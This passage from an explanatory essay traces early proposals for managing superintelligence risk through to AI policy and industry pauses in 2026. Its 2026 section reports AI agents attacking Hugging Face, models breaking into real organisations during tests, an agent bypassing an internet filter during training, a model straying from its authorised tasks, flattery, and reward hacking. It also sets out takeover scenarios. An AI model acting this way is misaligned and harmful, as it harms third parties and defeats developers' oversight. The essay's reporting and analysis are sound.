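Kurzweil answered Joy's fear of such a system by saying that the human immune system also sometimes attacks the body, yet nobody would want to live without one. The analogy leaves out the fact that billions of people have separate immune systems, so when one fails the others still work. A planetary immune system would protect a single biosphere, which might not survive even one failure. Kurzweil also accepted, in a judgement that has held up better than his timetable, that it was too early to design specific defences because nobody knew the threats in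 detail.

### Why Kurzweil had no comparable plan for AI

Each of Kurzweil's defences relied on something more capable than the threat. Nanorobots would protect people from viruses, and AI would protect them from harmful nanorobots, but he had no more capable technology to defend against AI itself. He thought a more intelligent system would get around any barrier people built, so no purely technical strategy could work. He proposed encouraging liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, hoping that machines developed in that society would share these values. He also favoured an open market, where customers would accept or reject each small advance. He admitted that the plan was vague and not foolproof.

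Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, found it puzzling that the section on dangers described scenarios for genetic engineering and nanorobots but none for AI. Elsewhere in the chapter, Kurzweil called unfriendly AI an even greater risk than hostile nanorobots, and in July he had described it as the most daunting challenge. But he outlined a 90-minute scenario in which nanorobots might destroy the world and gave no similar account of how an AI might do harm.

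Kurzweil wrote that AI would reflect human values "because it will be us". Hibbard asked, "But which of us?" He expected the rich and powerful to have AI first, and thought that, without regulation, it would widen the gap between winners and losers until some people were further above others than humans are above their pets. He said the same reasoning would justify leaving nuclear weapons unregulated, since the people who build and control them are also "us".

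The influenza article gave Hibbard a further argument. Kurzweil wanted governments and scientific bodies to control access to a virus, yet he warned against secretive government programmes for AI, even though he considered AI more dangerous. He expected secret control of AI to fail and drive work underground, because AI was emerging from many separate projects and would become part of everyday life. This suggests that control would be difficult, but it does not show that a market would be safe. Customers are much less able to reject a product that pleases them now and harms them later than one that visibly fails. OpenAI found this in 2025, when users' approval helped to make ChatGPT's responses too flattering.

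Hibbard also disputed the claim that greater intelligence always escapes. Designers could build a machine that did not want to get around its safeguards, he wrote, and such machines could then help to find and eliminate the ones that did. This would give AI the kind of defence that Kurzweil planned for the other technologies. However, it works only if somebody knows how to build the trustworthy machines and they are capable enough in time to catch the rest. Hibbard later found a serious error in his first design. Regulation, which he wanted in any case, could at most allow more time to get the design right.

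### Vinge's hope for more intelligent people

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) thought there were very good arguments that banning research is futile. He preferred to improve the odds of a soft takeoff through intelligence amplification. Thousands of researchers were already working on this, many without ever thinking about the Singularity. Amplification might let scientists keep up as events approached a runaway. Together with the internet, it could also let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow what was happening and give advice. Vinge thought people might then have some control over the transition, but he did not claim that this would slow it.

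Vinge also reported a strong objection from his friend Mike Gannis, who argued that evolution has left humans with millions of years of "bloody baggage" and that people who raise their own intelligence will take it with them. A machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Vinge agreed that this was a valid danger. But he thought nobody could ban secret military research on intelligence amplification, so he wanted to encourage public research and spread the benefits to as many people as possible. He reasoned that humanity as a whole is already wiser than any one person.

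Spreading the benefits guards against a small group gaining power over everyone else. It does much less to address Joy's worry, because it also makes the rare person who wants to cause a catastrophe more capable. In the situation Joy describes, one malicious person in a million is enough to cause one, and the good intentions of the other 999,999 help only if those people can defend themselves.

The AI systems of 2026 have made it harder to distinguish amplifying human abilities from building separate machines. An engineer who uses one to write code is more capable than before, as Vinge hoped. But engineers at AI companies also use them to build more capable AI, so amplification may advance the machines as fast as it helps people keep up.

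### Pauses in 2026

Joy complained in 2000 that society was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". In the summer of 2026 AI companies briefly used brakes of their own. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), a large group of its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Kurzweil had expected AI to defend people against dangerous technology and computer defences to respond within hours or days, but in this case the attackers were AI systems and OpenAI took about a week to find out.

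OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning intended to prepare its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to Rewrite Its Safety Rules Post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests, wrote in *Improving Our Alignment and Security Efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

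In September an OpenAI agent bypassed a filter on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Top AI Models After Agent Bypasses Internet Curbs* (September 2026) reported that the company stopped that run and paused all other training in which its most capable models could use tools. Reuters (September 2026) reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

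These pauses are much closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment than to Joy's proposal. They were temporary, covered particular kinds of training and followed failures the developers had already seen. No leading company stopped pursuing more capable AI. OpenAI's treatment of its current model, GPT-6 Astra, resembles the compromise Kurzweil and Joy suggested for the influenza genome. Axios reported in *OpenAI to Limit Access to Astra's Most Powerful Cyber Tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities, while other customers would use a restricted version.

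Competition limits how much restraint a company will show on its own. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic Eases AI Safety Restrictions to Avoid Slowing Development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Joy had warned that once a race over genetics, nanotechnology and robotics began, it would be very hard to end.

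*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from staff at AI companies, asked for ways to slow development. Amodei's September essay also called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, for global cooperation, and for outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that. Admitting evaluators does not make a company fall behind its competitors, as slowing down for long would.

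Kurzweil's claim that only a totalitarian state could stop dangerous research looks weaker for the largest AI models than for biology. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Centers Ranked by Power Capacity* (September 2026) put the biggest at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Inspectors could find a data center that large without having to search every college laboratory. His argument still applies to models that companies have released for anyone to download, because the copies would remain in use even if training were paused.

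## What laws and public action were proposed?

A company that pauses on its own can resume as soon as a competitor catches up. Hibbard wanted laws that would bind every developer, and his 2005 essay sets out a political programme for passing them. Yudkowsky doubted that a political campaign could succeed in time and preferred to rely on one small group of researchers. In 2007 the sociologist James Hughes proposed that governments license powerful machine minds.

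### Hibbard's programme

Hibbard wanted to start by educating the public, and he expected a confusing debate. People might welcome wealth without work but fear that idleness would ruin society. Armies could fight without risking their own citizens' lives, which might make wars easier to start. Religious believers might be disturbed when people made friends with conscious machines. Machines might come to rule the world, though he thought they would more likely rule on behalf of a human elite than for themselves.

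Hibbard wanted education to lead to a broad public movement like those for environmental protection, consumer safety and arms control. Those campaigns mostly began after people had seen the harm. Cars were already killing tens of thousands of Americans a year when Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, and Congress passed a car safety law the next year. Hibbard wanted people to organise before the dangerous product existed, but he did not explain how a movement could last for decades with no victims to speak for and no company to oppose.

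The movement would mainly demand that the law regulate the motives of intelligent machines. He reasoned that societies have to accept human nature as it evolved, but engineers choose a machine's motives, so the law should make them choose the long-term well-being of everyone. He had his own reward design in mind, but thought politics would have to settle questions such as how to weigh one person's happiness against another's.

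Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, argued that existing law would not be enough. Laws are written for people of roughly equal intelligence. They give different rights and responsibilities to people whose intelligence differs greatly from the average, such as children or people with mental disabilities. Some of these laws protect people, but in the first half of the twentieth century others forced sterilisation on them. Hibbard feared that people of ordinary intelligence would lose their say in politics once much more intelligent minds existed. Some people were already nearly a million times as rich as the average. If they could buy intelligence to match and live indefinitely, he expected them to end up owning the world.

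He also wanted public money for research, so that regulated projects would outcompete illegal ones. He proposed international treaties to spread both the rules and the benefits. He cited the treaties against chemical and biological weapons as a precedent for banning intelligent weapons, which he feared would let a small group rule without needing citizens as soldiers. He did not say how countries would verify such a ban, the kind of problem that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

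### Why Social Security?

Hibbard used the debate over the US pension system to raise machine intelligence as a political issue in 2005. President George W. Bush was campaigning that year to let workers put part of their contributions into private accounts, and both sides based their arguments on 75-year projections. Because the debate already depended on forecasts for the 2070s, it was hard to dismiss that decade as too distant to discuss.

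Social Security's trustees expected its trust fund to run out in 2041. Productivity had grown by 2.8% a year over the previous decade, well above the 1.6% the trustees assumed for 2013 to 2079. Over those 66 years, output per hour would multiply by about 2.9 at 1.6% growth and by about 6.2 at 2.8%. Faster growth would make the fund last longer, perhaps forever.

One proposed remedy was to raise the retirement age. Hans Moravec had suggested gradually lowering it until people retired at birth and everyone lived on a pension that machines paid for. In 2008 Hibbard added that private accounts were exactly the wrong reform, because people without jobs would have nothing to put in them.

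Hibbard did not discuss a complication in his example, which is that Social Security gets most of its money from a 12.4% tax on wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 60 are taxable wages, so the tax raises 7.4. If machines double output to 200 but taxable wages fall to 30, the tax raises only 3.7, and the pension fund runs out sooner even though the country is twice as rich. Higher productivity keeps the system solvent only if workers share in the gains or Congress finds something else to tax. This strengthens his case for an early debate, since changing the tax base of a national pension system takes years.

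The trustees' forecast has done well so far. US productivity grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. In 2025 the trustees still assumed long-run growth of 1.63%, with only 1.93% in their optimistic case, and expected the combined funds to run out in 2034. A central estimate near the historical average is defensible, but this narrow range leaves out the possibility that Hibbard wanted people to consider.

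In 2005 Hibbard attributed politicians' silence to ignorance or fear of ridicule. He later claimed in *Open Source AI* that many politicians knew about the coming Singularity but kept quiet for fear of alienating voters. He gave no evidence, and by then Congress had mentioned superhuman AI in a statute.

### The 2003 nanotechnology act

President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act on 3 December 2003. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for federal research into very small materials and devices. It also required the programme to ensure that researchers considered ethical, legal and environmental concerns. Congress included among these the possible use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

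The clause required research on these concerns and regular public discussions, for instance through citizens' panels. A later section ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines. The subjects listed for the study included self-replicating machines, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence, and AI. Joy and Kurzweil had been debating a similar list of dangers, and Kurzweil had testified to a House committee on the subject that April.

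Little of the resulting work was about AI. The council's 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*, treated responsible development mainly as a question of how tiny particles affect health and the environment. The National Science Foundation funded two university centres on nanotechnology and society, in Arizona and California. In March 2008 the Arizona centre made a real attempt at the public discussion the act required, bringing together 74 members of the public at six sites. They discussed technologies for human enhancement rather than machines more intelligent than people.

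Officials could easily satisfy the clause without thinking much about AI, because it covered only AI that came from nanotechnology and set no deadline or penalty. With a limited budget, they had good reason to start with particles that people might breathe in. Those particles were already in production, so scientists could measure their effects, while nobody could run a comparable test on superhuman AI. Ridicule did not keep the subject out of Congress altogether, but the mention in the act did not give anyone the job of working on it.

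### Everyone, most people, or one group

Yudkowsky classified strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a legislature, most voters or most countries in the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular task.

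Yudkowsky dismissed unanimous strategies, including most forms of relinquishment, as unworkable, though people kept proposing them. Hibbard's programme was majoritarian. Yudkowsky accepted that such campaigns sometimes succeed if they have decades, but warned that history books mostly cover the few movements that mattered and leave out the many that did not. He advised anyone unwilling to spend a whole life on a political campaign not to start one, and added that one life would not be enough. He considered raising a hundred million dollars hard, but still much easier than changing the politics of the world.

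Which strategy can work depends on what AI turns out to be like, and Yudkowsky set out the assumptions behind each.

| If this is true | Then this could work |
|---|---|
| The first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones | A majoritarian strategy |
| The first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a single Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can stop any number of hostile ones | An easy local strategy |
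| The first AI past some threshold can destroy humanity if it is hostile, or prevent hostile AIs from doing so if it is Friendly | A hard local strategy, which has to succeed the first time |
| One hostile AI can destroy humanity despite the Friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | Only a unanimous strategy, so in practice nothing |

Yudkowsky thought the third case most likely because he expected sharp jumps in machine intelligence. The first AI to pass the threshold might win by a very small margin. In one example, an AI invents nanotechnology six hours before its rival and uses that time to shut down the rival's project.

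He also argued that it was safer to plan for a sharp jump even if one never came, because an AI designed to stay Friendly through such a jump should also stay Friendly if it improved slowly. If progress turned out to be gradual, he thought people could switch to a majoritarian strategy.

The bridge comparison works for engineering but not for politics. Yudkowsky himself said that a majoritarian strategy takes decades. People who waited to build a movement until they could see that progress was gradual would have only the remaining years to build it. Technical work on the hard case does not educate voters or produce draft laws, so the two strategies needed to start at the same time.

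He did briefly describe laws that might help if the majoritarian assumptions held. Governments could require researchers to report publicly how they planned to make their AI Friendly, or penalise those whose AI did damage. Such laws would not prevent every mistake, but they might be enough if most AIs turned out well.

### Who would decide for everyone?

If one group builds the first very capable AI and that AI determines the future, the group has chosen for billions of people who never appointed it. Hibbard found the Singularity Institute's position puzzling because Yudkowsky had expressed contempt for politics and public opinion but also held that AI would cause a disaster unless its designers obeyed strict constraints. Hibbard asked who besides governments would enforce these constraints, and whether the institute meant to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments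 could react.

Hibbard compared AI designers to elected officials and company directors, who make decisions on behalf of others and may be tempted to serve themselves. He wanted the law to recognise the designers as agents of all humanity. To prevent corruption, they would have to publish their designs, which would also let outsiders look for errors. Publishing would also help malicious people, but he argued that well-meaning developers with public support could outcompete them and use their own AI to stop them. That argument fails if a stolen or copied design can do great harm before anyone responds.

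Yudkowsky had partly anticipated the complaint about power by proposing Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a method meant to keep programmers from imposing their own wishes. But the programmers would still have chosen the method, written the code and judged when it was ready, and nobody outside the group could have refused.

He had not changed his mind by 2013. In *conversation about MIRI strategy*, a record of a discussion that year with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, and summed up the mission as "just go do it". A later LessWrong forum post, *relitigating the race to build friendly ai*, objected that such a project would put its key staff in a position to seize enormous power and expose the world to a danger that most people did not want. The post also acknowledged that if the group waited for the world's consent, somebody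 else might build the machine first.

That dilemma is a good reason to fear a race, but it does not give any group the right to win one, because every competitor can make the same argument, including those the others consider dangerous.

### Licences for powerful minds

In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) wanted to connect people who worried about superintelligence with officials who already dealt with dangerous technology. He ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and gave the talk at the Singularity Institute's own conference in San Francisco, where he told the audience that hoping for three people in a computer lab to solve all the world's problems was magical thinking.

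He proposed different rules for different levels of power. Drivers need a licence to show that they are competent and not sociopaths, so an enhanced human or machine with abilities as dangerous as a car or a gun should need one too. Private citizens may not own nuclear weapons, so perhaps only governments accountable to their voters should control superintelligence above a certain level. He suggested that some technologies might have to be banned, and that in some situations delaying the Singularity might be better than dying.

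Hughes also wanted governments and security companies to extend the networks that detect computer viruses so that they could find self-willed machine intelligence on the internet. He cited the Storm Worm, a program in the news that week, which had infected up to two million computers and attacked the connections of researchers who tried to examine it. He argued that a program could be dangerous without human intelligence, since rats and bacteria cause plenty of trouble. He said governments already cooperated on dangerous software, citing the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which about 40 countries control exports of weapons and some advanced computing. But he had found hardly anybody in computer security who was thinking about future AI.

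The detectors would probably need AI of their own, and Hughes was not sure that people could control it. He compared the problem to a soldier taking an elephant into battle. This doubt was one reason he wanted people to enhance their own intelligence.

Hughes and Hibbard disagreed about what to regulate. Hibbard would have let a mind become superintelligent only if it had the right values. Hughes thought motives could drift or be edited, so his licences covered what a mind was able to do. He also worried about forcing values on a thinking being. If society may build machines that always put human interests first, he asked, may it also re-educate racists against their will? He thought machine minds that could understand and carry out their duties in a democracy should have rights, including the rights to own property and vote.

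Licensing AIs by their abilities is more practical than licensing them by their motives, because an examiner can test whether a system is able to break into a computer. It is still harder than licensing drivers, because an AI that behaves well during a test may behave differently elsewhere, as Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking later showed, and because an owner can run a million copies of a licensed program.

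### The objections to regulation

Hibbard had already answered many objections in a May 2003 message to SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity where most members opposed regulation.

The obvious worry was that rules would slow down responsible developers and let a reckless one win. Hibbard replied that an illegal project would be slowed down more, because it would have to hide its computers, staff and network use. Suppose that without regulation, lawful developers need 10 years and reckless ones need 12. If rules add 20% to the lawful developers' time and hiding adds 50% to the reckless ones', the lawful developers finish in 12 years and the reckless ones in 18. But a reckless project under a foreign government that allows such work doesn't have to hide, so it also finishes in 12 years and the lawful developers lose their two-year lead.

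Hibbard called the problem of unregulated countries "disturbing". He hoped that democracies would spread and cooperate, and expected their greater wealth to keep them ahead. That view was common in 2003, but it is much less convincing now that Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI.

Hibbard also expected governments to have far more resources than any outlaw. He imagined that once voters became alarmed, the US would fund a safe AI project on the scale of its defence budget, then $0.4 trillion a year. Spending did reach that scale, but most of it came from private companies. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon Capex Spending to Hit $725 Billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to invest roughly as much as that defence budget, after adjusting for inflation. Britain's Alignment Project, a public fund for research on making AI systems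 do what people intend, began in 2025 with £15 million.

Yudkowsky had a related objection to controlling hardware. Uranium is rare, but computers are in phones and dishwashers, and laptops eventually become as powerful as earlier supercomputers. He could imagine rules that effectively controlled the few most expensive machines, but would not rely on them to prevent AI altogether. He would neither campaign for such rules nor work hard to stop them, because he did not expect Friendly AI research to need supercomputers.

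He was right that such controls become less effective over time. They cannot work as a permanent ban, but they may last long enough for a good deal of research. If a training run costs $100 million and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same run costs $1 million after about 17 years. Better methods shorten that time.

Many people who hoped to enhance themselves saw regulation as an attack on their rights. Hibbard answered that nobody may experiment freely with nuclear or biological weapons, and that superintelligent minds would be more dangerous. This is a good answer for companies building machines. But he also wanted people who uploaded their minds into superior artificial brains to accept changes to their values, so that they would care about everyone's long-term happiness. A government with the power to rewrite its citizens' motives could abuse it terribly,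 and the comparison with weapons doesn't address that danger.

Hibbard largely agreed with critics who thought it was too early for rules. He wrote in 2003 that regulating AI at that stage would be counterproductive, because researchers had many experiments and nothing close to real intelligence. He wanted the public movement to start early but the rules to wait until machines approached the human level. This avoids most of the danger of writing detailed laws for the wrong technology, but it assumes that people will recognise when machines are near that level. AI systems in 2026 do some tasks better than almost any person and fail at others that people find easy, so there was never an obvious time to start regulating.

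Hibbard answered the objection that regulators would be incompetent by pointing out that governments had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project. He also wanted developers to bear the burden of proving that their designs were safe, which is sensible when somebody knows how to prove safety. He expected inspectors to read a machine's values from its design, but nobody can do this reliably with a language model, whose motives, if it has any, are spread across billions of numbers.

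### The law in late 2026

The European Union has the most extensive binding rules for the most capable models. Its AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks, and imposes extra duties on developers of those that could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model could cause such harm if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

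Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

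U.S. states have gone further than Congress. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, and it has protected employees who raise concerns. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, a small sum for these companies. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News's *NYS Commission Examining AI Impacts on Workforce* (October 2026). Both laws resemble the reporting rule that Yudkowsky mentioned in passing in 2006, though he thought such rules would be enough only if no single AI could cause a catastrophe.

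On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it in *Trump Says Top Tech Firms Have Signed Accord to 'Self-Police' AI Development* (September 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. No court can enforce these promises. Gizmodo (October 2026) reported that Trump had since named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Politicians no longer seem to fear ridicule for discussing the subject. Some companies now want more regulation. Reuters reported in *OpenAI Pushes for Mandatory National AI Safety Rules* (September 2026) that OpenAI had asked for binding national rules.

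| Proposal of 2005 to 2007 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public education about machine intelligence | Wide awareness, mostly through use of the products |
| A broad public movement | Campaigns and open letters, but nothing on the scale of environmentalism |
| Legal control of what machines want | Absent in the EU and the United States, apart from duties to assess risk |
| Public funding that keeps lawful projects ahead | Small beside private spending |
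| Published safety plans and penalties | Present in California, and in New York from 2027 |
| Licences for powerful AI | Absent from the EU and US laws described here |
| Government control of the most dangerous systems | Absent, since companies decide who gets access |
| A treaty on superintelligence | Absent |

The EU comes closest to Hibbard's central demand in a voluntary code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply with the act. The code calls on developers to consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, including whether it might deceive people, seek power or resist changes to its goals, but it does not specify which goals the model should have. China has gone further in prescribing values, and since 2023 has required AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". This rule mainly governs what the services may say, and the ruling party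 chose the values, whereas Hibbard had assumed they would be chosen through democratic debate.

International law has changed least. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets countries exempt activities that protect national security. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, Axios reported in *U.S. and China Agree to 'Super Intelligence' Dialogue Amid AI Tensions* (September 2026). The next exchange is due by November, but neither the channel nor the talks limit what either country may build.

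## Which organisations began the work, and what came of it?

Many of the people who made these proposals around 2005 worked for or advised a few small non-profit organisations, or spoke at their conferences. These organisations, none of which built a machine or passed a law, mattered mainly because of the people they brought together. Some of those people later studied AI safety or built AI.

### Five small organisations

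Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to prepare society for molecular manufacturing. It held members' meetings, awarded prizes and published the guideline, which Kurzweil supported, against free-living replicators. ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute* shows that the institute still exists and spent $3.75 million in 2024.

Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 to focus on molecular manufacturing, which they expected to arrive soon and disrupt armies and economies. In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler published a paper arguing that tiny factories would not need free-roaming robots that copy themselves. Without such robots, accidental runaway copying would be less likely, though somebody might still build them on purpose. The centre became less active around the end of the decade, when the technology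 seemed no closer.

Bostrom and Hughes set up the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2004. It had little money. It published essays and an online journal, mostly about the politics of human enhancement, with AI as one subject among many.

In November 2005 Bostrom also founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied large questions about the human future, including threats of extinction. It was part of Oxford University, so a philosopher could work on superintelligence there without giving up an academic career, which the other four organisations couldn't offer. In 2008 its researchers produced a detailed study of how engineers might copy a human brain into a computer, and Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book with Yudkowsky's chapter on AI.

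### What the Singularity Institute could afford

Only the Singularity Institute existed mainly because of superintelligence. Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it told the tax authorities until 2006 that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so it intended to build such an AI as well as study the risks.

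The institute made little progress. In July 2001 it began designing Flare, a programming language for its work, but shelved it in less than a year. A sympathetic profile, *Yudkowsky* (2005), explains that the staff came to see the project as a sign of how little they understood the theory. In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its supporters lived. By that autumn it had three full-time employees: an executive director, an advocacy director and Yudkowsky, who was the only researcher.

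In *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor reviewed the organisation's tax filings and found that it had only about $32,000 in the bank at the end of 2004. The 2005 figures imply a closing balance of $165,000, but the 2006 form starts from $95,000, probably because the 2005 form left out some expenses.

Larger donations began that winter, when Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 given by others. In 2007 three people gave a total of $323,000, including $125,000 from Thiel. The institute's staff told GiveWell (2011) that by early 2011 it was spending around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and some visiting fellows got a room, meals and $1,500 a month.

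So the institute was never able to carry out the plan described on its tax forms, and it produced writing instead. Besides the work on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on clear thinking, and in 2009 the institute founded the forum LessWrong around them. This was partly a way to recruit; in 2003 he had told supporters that he planned a book on rationality to attract talented people.

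### Accelerating Change and the Singularity Summit

The Accelerating Change conference, where Vinge gave his talk on soft and hard takeoff, took place at Stanford in September 2005. The Acceleration Studies Foundation, led by the futurist John Smart, had run the series since 2003. The organisers treated superintelligence as one part of a general acceleration of technology.

The first Singularity Summit, a free event at Stanford on 13 May 2006, centred on superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2006) circulated the programme in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, with a question for each main speaker. Kurzweil was to discuss whether the takeoff would be soft or hard and how humans could stay in control. Yudkowsky was to discuss how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had just won a $2 million race for driverless cars, was to compare AI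 with human skills.

Three days before the meeting, Hibbard (2006) complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that nobody on the programme would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He thought Bostrom might mention regulation, though Bostrom had never written in favour of regulating AI, and he expected no support for it from Kurzweil or Yudkowsky. The environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies altogether, which Hibbard thought wrong and politically impossible. Hibbard could not understand why the organisers had left out Hughes.

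The complaint was fair, because an audience that hears only from people who want to build a technology and from someone who wants to ban it learns little about the policies in between. The organisers weren't avoiding criticism, though, since they had invited sceptics and an opponent as well as enthusiasts. A correspondent suggested that Hibbard submit questions to the speakers, and he did. The next year the institute did invite Hughes, who proposed his licences there.

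The Summit became the institute's best-known activity. The 2007 meeting cost about $102,000, and by 2010 ticket sales and sponsors more than covered the conference's costs. Scientists, investors and journalists attended. The institute sold the conference in 2012 and took the name MIRI in January 2013, as it turned from publicity to mathematical research.

### From the early groups to a research field

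Mainstream AI researchers had begun to study the subject by then. In 2008 and 2009 the main American AI association ran a panel on the long-term future of the field. Its members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, but agreed that there should be more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

The argument reached a far larger audience in 2014 with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligent machine might gain such a lead that nobody could stop it, and that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. He added that nearly every goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and remove threats. In one of his examples, an AI whose goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, converts the Solar System into computing hardware.

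Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is the clearest product of the early organisations. He wrote it at FHI, and he had been on the Singularity Institute's advisory board since 2004. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) calls it the most detailed argument for a particular risk from AI, and says that, as far as its researchers knew, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were the first to make several of the supporting arguments.

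The cosmologist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had become concerned about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays. In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, with MIRI's help, and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included several of the world's best-known AI researchers. Elon Musk, who had recommended *Superintelligence* to his followers the previous August, then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. More than 300 groups applied, asking for nearly $100 million in total.

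The signatures are weaker evidence of influence than the money. The letter was mild enough for people to sign without believing that anyone could lose control of an AI, and GiveWell was unsure how many signatories believed this. But GiveWell found that mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject little attention before the letter.

In 2016 Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Russell knew the earlier work well. The 2009 edition of his standard AI textbook discusses Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, and he brought up Bostrom's paperclip example in an interview with GiveWell months before *Superintelligence* appeared. But his technical approach came from his own research on how machines might infer goals from behaviour, which he began in 1998, before the Singularity Institute existed. The early writers probably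 changed what he thought the method was for.

Most of the new money went to research, which suited Yudkowsky's programme better than Hibbard's. In 2015, GiveWell thought it was too early to campaign for regulation because people understood the risks and the options too poorly. It also expected technical research to make regulation seem less necessary. This was a reasonable judgement at the time, but it left the field with few people working on law when chatbots arrived seven years later.

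### One institute closes and another changes course

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy had barred it from raising money or hiring since 2020, and then declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Being part of the university had made FHI respectable, but it also meant that others could shut it down. Much of its work continued elsewhere. Its AI policy group, for instance, had already left to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

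MIRI lasted longer but gave up its original plan. It grew steadily after 2013, with large grants from Open Philanthropy and gifts of cryptocurrency, as the filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show.

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.9 million | $0.6 million |
| 2015 | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| 2020 | $7.8 million | $7.7 million |
| 2021 | $25.6 million | $6.8 million |
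| 2024 | $1.5 million | $6.5 million |

The growth did not solve the problem MIRI had set itself. In 2023 MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public warning, a change it announced in January 2024. It now wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward machines more intelligent than people, and set up a team to work out how such an agreement might operate. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

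In 2006, Yudkowsky had advised nearly the opposite, warning against relying on political campaigns or universal cooperation. He had found no new reason to trust governments, but he had concluded that technical work would not be finished in time, which left a treaty as the remaining option, however unlikely. If MIRI had started on the politics in 2006, it would have had 17 more years for the work, but it might equally have been ignored throughout.

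MIRI had net assets of $15.2 million at the end of 2024, after losing almost $5 million that year. At that rate, it could continue for about three years without new donors. It held a public fundraiser in late 2025.

### How many people work on AI safety?

In 2005 only a handful of people worked full time on the safety of superintelligence. Stephen McAleese estimated that there were about 400 in 2022, 300 of them doing technical work. In September 2025 he estimated 1,100, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy. The number grew by about 40% a year between the two estimates, though some of that growth may be due to a more complete list of organisations.

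These totals are rough because they depend on whether to count people whose work improves both a product's safety and its sales, such as a researcher who makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. Even on a generous count, the field is small compared with OpenAI alone, which employed several thousand people in 2025.

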